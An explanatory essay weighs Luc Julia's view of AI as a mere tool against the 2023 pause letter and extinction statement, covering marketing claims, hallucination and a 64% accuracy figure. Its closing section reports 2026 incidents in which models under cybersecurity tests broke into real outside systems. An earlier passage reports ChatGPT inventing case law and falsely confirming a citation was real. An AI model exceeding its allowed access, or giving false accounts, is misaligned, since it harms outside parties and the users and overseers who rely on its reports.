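# Luc Julia on the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement

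## The two 2023 warnings and what Luc Julia said about AI risk

Luc Julia is a French-American engineer who helped design Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and wrote the 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"). He has a reputation for saying that talk of human extinction through AI is marketing or a distraction, and that the real problems are misuse and unreliable systems.

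Two warnings brought AI risk to a wide public in 2023, within months of the release of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a single sentence (the extinction statement) ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

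Julia is not known to have mentioned either text by name. In his known remarks from 2023, he answers general questions about AI. How far those remarks count as a reply depends on what each text asked for.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released that same month. The pause should be public and verifiable, and it should include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

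A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the Institute did not want to ban AI research as a whole or systems already on the market.

The signatories gave their reasons as four questions. They asked whether people should let machines flood the public with propaganda and falsehood, and whether to automate all jobs, even the satisfying ones. They also asked whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Specialists usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The signatories shared that worry, since they wrote that nobody, including the creators, could reliably control the newest models.

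The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its notes cite both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models. Someone who found the talk of nonhuman minds far-fetched could still have signed out of concern about propaganda or jobs.

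Much of the rest of the letter proposes ordinary regulation. The signatories wanted new authorities for AI, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic, audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They also wanted developers to refocus their research on making existing systems more accurate, robust and transparent. That last request resembles Julia's own complaints about unreliable systems, which makes it harder to treat him as an opponent of the whole letter.

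Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first signatories for Fortune on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 31,000. They included Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri Inc., the start-up Apple bought to get the voice assistant, but not Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The signatories used OpenAI's own words against it. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now."

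### The extinction statement

Altman did sign the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the statement's one sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sets no threshold or deadline, proposes no measure for anybody to carry out, and doesn't explain how the extinction would come about.

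The statement's brevity helped bring together people who would not have agreed on a policy. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joining Altman. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

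Extinction is the extreme case of what researchers call existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The one-sentence statement leaves out present harms, but in the press release Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. He argued that industry and governments "need to also seriously confront" a possible threat to human existence. He wanted guardrails and institutions in place early, and compared the situation to the period when nuclear scientists had begun discussing the atomic bomb but had not yet built it. These were general aims, and signing the statement did not commit anyone to stop training AI systems.

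So a person could support either text without supporting the other. A signatory of the extinction statement could go on building larger models, as OpenAI did under Altman, and someone who thought extinction was a fantasy could support the pause to protect elections or jobs. An objection to one text therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. This matters particularly for the charge of marketing, because the pause letter would have halted the leading laboratories' most advanced work, while the extinction statement required nothing immediate of its corporate signatories.

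### Julia's work and his thesis

Julia's background is in designing interfaces between people and machines. Groupe Renault (2021) described his career when it hired him. He was born in Toulouse and took a doctorate in computer science at the École nationale supérieure des télécommunications in Paris. In 1994 he joined SRI International, a Californian research institute, where he created a centre for human-computer interaction. In 1997 he and a friend filed the patents for what became Siri, and in 1999 he presented a forerunner called "The Assistant". He became chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard in 2010, led Apple's Siri development teams from 2011 and moved to Samsung in 2012 as a senior vice president and chief technology officer. Renault made him its chief scientific officer in April 2021, so he held that post when both warnings appeared.

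Julia no longer holds the Renault post. La Lettre's *Comment François Provost efface l'héritage IA de Luc Julia chez Renault* (2026) dates his departure, amid disagreement, to about ten months before October 2026. Renault's new chief executive, François Provost, had less affinity with Julia than his predecessor, Luca de Meo, did, and the company has since removed the post from its organisation chart. The citizen-journalism site AgoraVox published an interview with Julia the following month, introducing him as an expert in AI and connected objects without naming an employer.

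Julia's best-known claim is that artificial intelligence does not exist. In Interactions UTC's *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, an undated article from his Renault years, he explained: "The artificial intelligence that doesn't exist is the one that works like ours." In his view, existing AI is a collection of tools, each made for a given task and better than people at it. He includes the abacus and Pascal's 17th-century calculating machine among them, along with generative AI. He compares these tools to a hammer, which can drive a nail or smash a skull but is in a person's hand either way. Interstices, a French site about computing research, similarly takes the book's title to mean that today's AI is powerful but very unlike its image in science fiction. When the book came out, Colombain (2019), in *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas"*, presented it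 on franceinfo as a challenge to the marketing talk around AI. That was four years before either warning, so the thesis did not begin as a response to them.

Julia's thesis conflicts with the pause letter's language of "digital minds" and of nonhuman minds that replace us. Even if the thesis is right, it counts less against the extinction statement, which does not specify how AI would cause extinction. A person who used an AI system to help cause a catastrophe would be holding the hammer in Julia's sense, and the result could still be extinction. Loss of control requires a machine that does something its operators did not intend and cannot stop, but such a machine would not obviously have to think as people do. Ruling this out would take a separate argument that tools never behave that way.

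### The record from 2023

One French commentary, which Julia did not write, did set him against the pause letter. European Scientist's *ChatGPT un nouvel outil au service de l'algorithmocratie* discussed the call for a moratorium and referred readers who wanted to "arrêter de fantasmer" (stop fantasising) to a lecture in which Julia argued that there is no such thing as artificial intelligence. He had given the lecture at a data science conference in 2022, before the letter existed. The commentary shows that his thesis was available to people who doubted the letter, but not what he thought of a six-month pause.

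The commentary is also milder about the pause than this use of Julia might suggest. Its main comparison is with genetic engineering. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California, a 16-month moratorium followed, until official American guidelines were ready. Biotechnology kept developing afterwards, and European Scientist expected language models to do the same. In its view, a pause would probably change little in the long run, though it could be a healthy occasion for asking questions if people avoided alarmism. It considered the dangers real, but said they lie in people handing over their judgement to a machine or absorbing the ideology of its makers.

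Julia's fullest statement from 2023 is an interview with Le Cercle des économistes, a French circle of economists. The interview, *AI, work, new technologies*, is undated, but the interviewer looks back on ChatGPT as the technology news of 2023. Julia also says AI has been evolving for 67 years, which gives 2023 when counted from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop where researchers named the field. The interviewer asked him whether AI is a positive revolution for work, how to measure its productivity gains and risks in the short and long term, which sectors it would affect over ten years, and whether it offers people a greater horizon of happiness. None of these questions concerns the pause letter or the extinction statement, and Julia mentions neither.

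But his answers do overlap with the letter's worries. On the first question, he dismissed the premise: "AI is not a revolution: the only real revolution is that of 1789." He thought the change was in access, because anybody could now use these systems in plain language without knowing how to code. The signatories, by contrast, described an out-of-control race towards ever more powerful minds.

Julia declined to forecast the future of employment but still made some predictions. He argued that new technology does not necessarily lead to job cuts, and that refusing it can cause them. His example was French industry, which he said disappeared "precisely because we didn't want to robotize". He expected generative AI to affect intellectual work more than manual work, and support functions most of all, meaning office jobs in which people produce documents. Journalists would have more to do, he said,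 because the truth would become harder to find and somebody would have to check it. The signatories had asked whether we should automate away all the jobs. Julia was not asked that question, but he would presumably have replied that automation does not work that way. He gave no figures to support this view and admitted that there was not yet much hindsight to go on.

Julia could have raised extinction when he was asked about risks, since the question covered the long term as well as the short. He spoke instead of powerful tools that people can use for anything, and of invented answers. Later he said, "It's the man 'who's evil,' not the technology." The omission of extinction is weak evidence of his views, because the interviewer was asking about the workplace, and someone who did fear extinction might well have replied with false citations and bad biographies. The remark about evil is more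 informative because it rules out a system causing harm that nobody chose, although he made it in answer to a question about happiness.

His views on regulation come closest to the substance of the pause letter, whose signatories also wanted rules. In the Interactions UTC article he supports rules both on which tools are acceptable and on how people use them. But he objects to the European Union's AI Act, a law that sorts applications by level of risk, because he thinks the categories are too coarse and the process is too slow. His example is facial recognition. Most people associate it with mass surveillance, which he also finds unacceptable, but surgeons could use it to repair faces. He would be delighted if the EU could exempt that use within a month, but he expects it to take three years "while other countries move forward".

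Julia objected to a three-year wait for a surgical tool, so he probably would not have welcomed a general halt to training, even for six months. That inference is not very secure, because the pause letter applied only to training models beyond GPT-4, and surgeons could have kept the facial recognition they had. Julia could have wanted both quick decisions about particular uses and a delay in training the most advanced models. The article does not indicate whether he had considered that combination.

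His more recent remarks do not fill the gap either. Jean Robin's interview with him in November 2026 appeared in AgoraVox as *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026), or "Elon Musk has been lying since 2014". This is not clearly a verdict on the pause letter, although Musk was its most famous signatory, because the accusation starts nine years before the letter and the headline does not specify the lie.

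## Is talk of extinction marketing or a distraction?

People who call the 2023 warnings marketing may mean that the signatories do not believe what they signed, that the warnings are good for the signatories' companies, or that the warnings are false and AI is not going to wipe anybody out. If Julia's accusation against Musk concerns AI risk at all, it is of the first kind, an accusation of dishonesty.

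In the French trade-union press, NVO's *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) ("Why AI is not going to kill us all within ten years") mixes claims about motive, influence and the danger itself. In the rest of the title, the magazine adds that tech bosses want to frighten us, a claim about their motive. It describes the fear as a belief that researchers have tirelessly refuted and that lets technology giants steer public debate and influence regulation. Only the refutation, if it holds, is evidence about the danger.

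Sam Altman of OpenAI could disbelieve the extinction statement he signed and make a fortune from it, and AI could still be dangerous. In the same way, a company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, and its head of sales may privately think that fear is overdone, but neither fact changes how often houses burn down.

Motives matter when a warning rests on the authority of the person giving it. If Altman's worry were the only reason to worry about extinction, learning that he was pretending would remove that reason, but it would not show that there is no risk.

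Julia himself is not known to have described talk of extinction as marketing. The journalist Colombain wrote in 2019 that Julia was challenging the "discours marketing" around AI, but the phrase was Colombain's. A harsher remark by Julia is the headline of a 2025 interview in the Luxembourg magazine Delano, *There’s no point in developing these big ‘things’ like OpenAI*. The remark is about whether such systems are worth building, and someone who holds that view would have lost little if the pause letter had succeeded.

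The AgoraVox headline "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014" ("Elon Musk has been lying since 2014") could refer to more than one alleged lie. Musk began calling AI one of humanity's greatest threats during the 2010s (Fortune, 2023), and Julia may mean that. But Julia also holds that the self-driving car will never exist, and Musk's car company has promised one for years, so the alleged lie may be about cars and have nothing to do with extinction.

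### What the signatories had to gain

The charge of self-interest fits Musk best. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the Institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Within weeks of the letter, Musk announced plans for a ChatGPT rival, "TruthGPT", in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). By July he had launched an AI company, xAI. The letter would have paused work only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a newcomer without such a system could have spent the six months catching up.

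Musk also told the VivaTech conference in France that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," but said he had wanted to call for one for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). This could be posturing, but someone can fear AI and still doubt that a pause would work. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about the technology, thought the call made no sense because the research would then happen in China.

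Musk justified building AI by arguing that a system that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. That theory is convenient for someone starting an AI company, but he may still believe it.

His views on regulation have since moved closer to his interests. At VivaTech he called for strong regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he wanted the leading AI companies to review one another's models before release, with government only as a last resort. This shift is much better evidence of how he wants governments to treat his company than of whether he fears extinction.

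Altman's conflict of interest was simpler, because he was already selling the product he warned about. He had described the bad case for AI as "lights-out for all of us", which Fortune (2023) quoted that July. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March that such "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a man in Altman's job. The reasoning is that if a product is powerful enough to end the world, it must also be able to do a customer's paperwork. The argument reappeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) on the day the extinction statement came out.

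The sociologist Antonio Casilli made a similar case in France three weeks later. In *What is 'AI Anxiety'?*, Casilli (2023) argued that the panic about AI was not spontaneous, and that AI producers themselves often spread alarming stories to cultivate the idea of an almost magical technology beyond human control.

But Altman voiced this fear before he had a chatbot to advertise. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction. If fear helped sell ChatGPT, he had a commercial reason to keep raising it, yet he played it down while the company was still growing fast.

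A cynic could answer that fear was useful while a new laboratory with a safety mission needed money and researchers, and became a nuisance once the company had customers and regulators to reassure. Altman's public remarks fit that explanation about as well as they fit another, that he was frightened and then became less so or learned to keep quiet about it.

The marketing charge is weak against Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement without a comparable product to sell. An essay in Undark applied the charge to scientists, arguing that "Doomsaying is great marketing" because a technology that could end human existence makes the people working on it look important. It also predicted donations to computer science laboratories willing to talk about the long-term future. Some researchers may well have had such motives. But Hinton and Bengio had already won the Turing Award,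 so looking more important would gain them little, and Hinton gave up a job at Google so that he could speak freely.

Most heads of the largest technology companies did not use talk of extinction as advertising either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that rivals people in all areas. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

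There were exceptions. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* listed Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, among the signatories of the extinction statement. But the leaders of these companies mostly chose to sound reassuring, even though they had plenty of AI to sell, so the marketing argument is a weak explanation for the industry as a whole. The argument is more plausible for young laboratories, which had to persuade investors and recruits that they were working on the most important technology in history.

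### Strategy or sincere fear

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has published one of the more developed arguments that talk of extinction is calculated. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by advertising an enormous future danger, whereas even the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophes. In his account, advertising this danger makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology.

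Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. None of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it. The European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril writes that the executives probably saw the power of the story and pushed ahead, without needing a secret meeting to arrange this.

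The point about the moratorium is weaker than it looks, because the executives of the major AI companies had not signed the pause letter, as the Los Angeles Times noted, and so broke no promise by continuing to develop AI. The signatories had asked for a pause that included everyone, which never began. Musk is harder to defend, for the reasons above.

The episode with von der Leyen is better evidence, because the theory predicts that combination of distant catastrophe and voluntary rules. But we can't tell from it whether she would have defended the AI Act more firmly if nobody had mentioned extinction. AI companies had reason to lobby against the Act in any case.

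Another version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves, often to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. When the extinction statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation, and he noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and was then included when lawmakers wrote it.

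The companies' later conduct does not fit well with the idea that they wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers, and the governor vetoed it. Companies with that motive might have been expected to support the bill, or at least to negotiate for a version they liked. Their opposition does fit Kayser-Bril's view that they talk about extinction to avoid binding rules. It is also what one would expect if their executives are sincerely worried but answer to investors who aren't.

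In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon also said that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed. He put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

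Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. It would have been a strange sales pitch, because investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but presumably not that its maker has no plan for controlling what comes next. The warnings may not have helped business with the wider public either. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who repeatedly told people that AI could replace them or worse, and who now seem baffled that people believed it.

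Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's sincerity than statements. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules for the leading laboratories, including outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture.

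Unlike a signature, the pause lost OpenAI time in a close race. But it lasted only eleven days, and a company can stop after a security failure because it fears lawsuits or embarrassment rather than extinction. Amodei's proposal would restrict both Anthropic and its competitors, but some competitors could less easily afford to comply. So Sacks could be right about whom the rules would help but wrong about why Amodei wants them. A proposal also has little effect on Anthropic's business until it becomes law. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as company strategy, although former employees can still own shares.

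If all these people are sincere, then some of those closest to the technology are afraid of it. They know their systems better than outsiders do, but they have also built their careers on the belief that AI will be enormously powerful, and they could be overestimating its power.

### Julia's own interests

If Altman's job is a reason to discount his warning, Julia's job is relevant too. Ampere's *Luc Julia*, an undated company biography, lists him as chief AI officer of Ampere, Renault's electric car business, in addition to his post at Renault itself. Promoting AI was part of his work. In The Buzz Business' *Driving the future of technology*, a profile of Renault, he said that software and AI were "playing a major role in shaping the future of the car industry", and he led projects meant to make cars safer and smarter.

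A carmaker that puts AI in its vehicles benefits if customers think of AI as an ordinary tool. Julia was also selling a book whose title denied that artificial intelligence exists, and he was a headline speaker on the subject at conferences. Talk of superintelligence makes his argument topical, but his book would look wrong if the idea became widely accepted.

Julia's defence would resemble Altman's. He published the thesis in 2019, before Renault hired him, so it did not come from that job. But he had interests then too, since he was running Samsung's AI research laboratory, as Colombain reported. A pause on the largest language models would also have had little effect on Renault, so he had less reason to oppose one than OpenAI did.

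Aidan Gomez is a clearer case of reassurance from an interested party. His company, Cohere, develops AI models and was worth about $2 billion when he called the pause "not plausibly implementable", as Mollman reported. This interest doesn't show that Gomez was wrong, and the same goes for Julia. Julia's claim that AI is a tool in human hands should be judged on its merits, regardless of who paid him.

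### The distraction claim

A separate complaint is that the warnings are a distraction, which can be fair even if every signatory was honest. Some of the researchers whose work the pause letter cites raised this complaint within days. PC Gamer quoted one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut complained that important risks short of extinction do not get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Gomez, who works in the industry, called the debate about a takeover by superintelligence "an absurd use of our time and the public's mindspace".

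Julia is not known to have argued that talk of extinction is marketing or a distraction. When asked about risks in 2023, he talked about people misusing AI and AI making up answers, but that does not amount to saying that talk of extinction draws attention away from those problems.

People who make this complaint seldom state its premise, that attention to extinction takes attention away from other harms. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety rejected that premise, replying that societies can manage several risks at once. The extinction statement itself puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and people can worry about pandemics without ceasing to worry about nuclear weapons.

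Whether Hendrycks is right depends on which resource is supposed to be scarce. Public concern is probably the least scarce, since a person who reads that AI might end the world may become more suspicious of AI in general, including the software that sorts job applications. Researchers can test this by showing people different news stories and then asking what worries them. But a result in Hendrycks's favour would not settle the matter, because a parliamentary committee may not have time to hold hearings on everything that worries voters.

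People can worry about extinction and present harms at once, but lawmakers have limited time, and Kayser-Bril's evidence bears on how they use it. He argues that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias, so it displaced the harms they had been discussing. Establishing this would require evidence that particular provisions or hearings on present harms were dropped because lawmakers turned to extinction instead. A change in the language of speeches is some evidence, but politicians can change what they say without changing what they work on.

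Research money is limited too. A university that hires a specialist in loss of control over AI may have one fewer post for someone who studies discrimination. Undark's essayist, however, expected the extinction statement to lead only to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, "a pittance" compared with the effort needed to reverse AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. If that is right, the statement took little money away from those problems, and a better complaint would be that it let governments appear to act while spending little.

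Some measures serve both purposes. The audits, legal liability and watermarks proposed in the pause letter would help against fraud and misinformation whether or not machines ever escape human control. The distraction claim is therefore weaker against the letter, which was Mitchell's target, than against the extinction statement, which contains no measures. Dori-Hacohen, one of the critics, argued that AI does not need human-level intelligence to worsen existential challenges such as climate change. If so, work on today's systems is partly work on existential risk.

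Even where there is a real trade-off, calling talk of extinction a distraction assumes that the risk is small. A legislator's hour on extinction is well spent if Hubinger's 10% estimate is anywhere near right. Gomez could call the debate absurd because he thought the danger remote. So anyone who makes this complaint still has to argue that extinction is unlikely.

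## Are misuse and unreliability the real problems?

Julia's best argument for dismissing the risk of extinction would rest on his view that AI is only a tool. If so, it has no aims of its own, and harm comes from people misusing it or from it malfunctioning. When his 2019 book came out, ActuIA, a French site about AI, reported that he preferred the term "augmented intelligence".

Julia's example of misuse, in the interview with Le Cercle des économistes, is the deepfake, a convincing fake image or recording made with AI. He links the danger to how easy these systems have become to use. This worry is sensible, but it doesn't obviously favour leaving AI developers alone. If people will use a tool for bad ends, its power matters a great deal. Governments restrict explosives because people can misuse them, even though explosives have no intentions of their own. Someone who fully accepted Julia's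 premise could therefore still support the pause letter, arguing that nobody should have a stronger tool until there are safeguards against its abuse.

### Invented answers

Julia's other main concern is hallucination, when a language model produces false statements as if they were fact. He said that if you ask for a biography of a well-known person, you may find a lot of errors, because these systems "are meant to give an answer no matter what". He thought that using them at work could lead to very poor results, and mentioned a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to write a court submission that cited nonexistent case law.

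He did not name the case, but the description fits Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline in New York. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Some experimental evidence supports Julia's explanation. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023) included questions with no available answer in its tests of ChatGPT. The version based on GPT-3.5 recognised only 26.63% of them as unanswerable, and the version based on GPT-4 recognised 14.29%. So, at least in 2023, the stronger model was worse at recognising when it could not answer. The paper also found that ChatGPT was less reliable in law and science than in recreation and technology.

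But "no matter what" is too strong. The same researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to answer questions it could have answered, and that these refusals usually cited information being "not mentioned" rather than a lack of knowledge. How often models decline to answer depends partly on how their developers train them. Developers are therefore partly responsible for hallucination, whereas Julia's remedy mostly concerns the user.

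Julia's remedy in the interview is to know the technology's limits and check its output. He proposes no regulation there, although elsewhere he supports rules for particular tools and uses. He also mentions fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on an organisation's own data, and says this turns it into a specialist with "much finer levels of relevance". This may partly explain why he later told Delano there was no point in developing big systems like OpenAI's, but the link is a guess.

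Checking works well when it takes much less time than doing the job. A lawyer can look up a citation in a couple of minutes using a source other than ChatGPT. Checking works less well for people who ask about a subject they don't know, because they may not know which claims to check. It also uses up some of the time that AI saves, and Julia gives those savings as one of the main benefits of AI at work. Fine-tuning could improve a model's knowledge of a company's contracts, for example, but the model may still invent an answer when the contracts don't contain one.

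### The 64% figure

People also associate Julia with the claim that ChatGPT is right about 64% of the time. The figure probably comes from a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT was 63.41% accurate on average in ten categories of reasoning, and concluded that it was "an unreliable reasoner". The numbers don't quite match, but the paper went through at least four versions, and an earlier one may have given a slightly different average.

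The researchers took small samples from existing test sets, typically 30 questions each, put them to ChatGPT through its ordinary website and checked the answers by hand. They used the version of 15 December 2022, about two weeks after the product's release. Grouped by category, the scores are:

| Type of reasoning | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical (completing patterns in strings of letters) | 30 of 30 | 100% |
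| Commonsense | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Abductive (choosing the likeliest explanation) | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Temporal | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Deductive | 75 of 90 | 83% |
| Causal | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Spatial | 87 of 184 | 47% |
| Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Inductive | 33 of 90 | 37% |
| Multi-hop (combining several facts) | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Total | 402 of 634 | 63.41% |

The famous figure is 402 divided by 634, not an average of the ten categories, which would be about 68%. Spatial puzzles make up 29% of the questions only because the researchers used more tests of that kind. In these puzzles, ChatGPT had to work out where things were from descriptions such as "W is at K's 3 o'clock". Without them, its score rises to exactly 70%.

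The total also counts 60 questions twice. Bang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 deductive and 30 inductive questions, first as they stood and then with an explicit request for a reasonable inference. Its score on the inductive questions rose from 0 to 20 out of 30. The total would be 62% with only the plain versions and 67% with only the prompted ones. For mathematics, the paper's table lists 13 correct answers, but its text lists 7. The published average requires 13.

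None of this makes it a bad paper. The researchers wanted to find out which kinds of reasoning ChatGPT was good at, and they say plainly that the samples were small. With 30 questions, three more right answers raise a score by ten percentage points. But the overall average depends on the mix of questions, which does not resemble what people ask a chatbot, since few users would ask questions such as what is at K's 3 o'clock.

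The average also doesn't measure truthfulness, which Bang and colleagues tested separately. ChatGPT judged 46 of 50 scientific claims about COVID-19 correctly, or 92%. On social claims about the disease it got 22 of 30 right, not counting the claims it refused to judge. They also gave it 66 questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common human falsehoods, and it failed to answer truthfully 35.38% of the time. The remaining 64.62% might be the source of Julia's number instead, but it would be a poor measure of how often ChatGPT is truthful in general, because the questions were designed to produce false answers.

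The number is also old, whichever result it comes from. Bang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in October 2023 and found it generally better at reasoning, especially in several of the categories where ChatGPT had been weak. In June 2025 the French Senate's economic affairs committee called Julia to a public hearing, scheduled for the 18th (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). By then the ChatGPT that scored 63.41% was two and a half years old, and a legislator would have learned very little from the number about how reliable current chatbots were. The philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who makes videos under the name Monsieur Phi, later criticised Julia's testimony.

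More recent results can look worse. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity handle the news. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) summarises the result in its title. The examples include wrong answers about who was Pope and who was Chancellor of Germany. Both offices had changed hands that May, so some of these answers may have been out of date rather than invented.

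The two studies measured different things, so the 45% figure does not mean that chatbots were 55% accurate, or that they had become less accurate since 2022. The Catalan newspaper Ara (2025) explained that the 45% included value judgements and false attributions as well as inaccuracies. An answer can have one of these faults and still be mostly true, while a spatial puzzle has one right answer. The news study is better evidence for Julia's concern than the 64% figure, because people really do ask chatbots about the news. It supports the claim that AI assistants were still unreliable on current events three years after ChatGPT appeared. Neither study gives a general rate of truth, and no single number could, because the rate depends on the question, the model and what counts as an error.

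### Julia's concerns and the pause letter

The pause letter's signatories shared Julia's concern about falsehood and unreliable systems, but they wanted developers to fix the tools, while Julia tells users to learn the tools' limits and check the results. The signatories have the better case on hallucination, at least if Julia is right that systems invent answers because their makers built them always to give one. In that case, the makers can do more about the problem than millions of separate users can. Users will still need to check results in the meantime, so the two approaches are compatible.

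The more serious disagreement is over loss of control and whether to stop training more powerful systems because of it. Julia could accept everything the signatories wrote about propaganda and accuracy and still think a halt was pointless, because he sees even more powerful AI as a tool. Evidence about deepfakes and false citations can't settle this disagreement, however bad those problems are, because it depends on whether AI does only what people choose.

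### Does a tool do only what people choose?

The person holding a hammer chooses how to use it. Julia's own work on cars is already more complicated. In *AI in service of mobility*, an interview about electric cars in Politique Internationale, he said that AI can encourage a speeding driver to brake, and can identify an immediate danger and supply a solution. He also described the modern car as a "constantly evolving object", because its software keeps changing after the sale. Engineers at the carmaker made these choices for the driver, who did not ask for the warning and may not know what the latest update changed.

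This is only a small problem for Julia, because he can say that people still decide, even if they aren't always the tool's users. Hallucination is harder for him to explain. The lawyers in the Avianca case wanted real precedents, and OpenAI presumably did not want ChatGPT to invent any, so nobody chose the false citations. Julia can call this a defect, like a hammer whose head flies off, and defects are already half of his complaint about AI. But then his remark that it is "the man 'who's evil'", and not the technology, can't explain every harm AI does.

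A series of incidents in 2026 is harder still for him to explain. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

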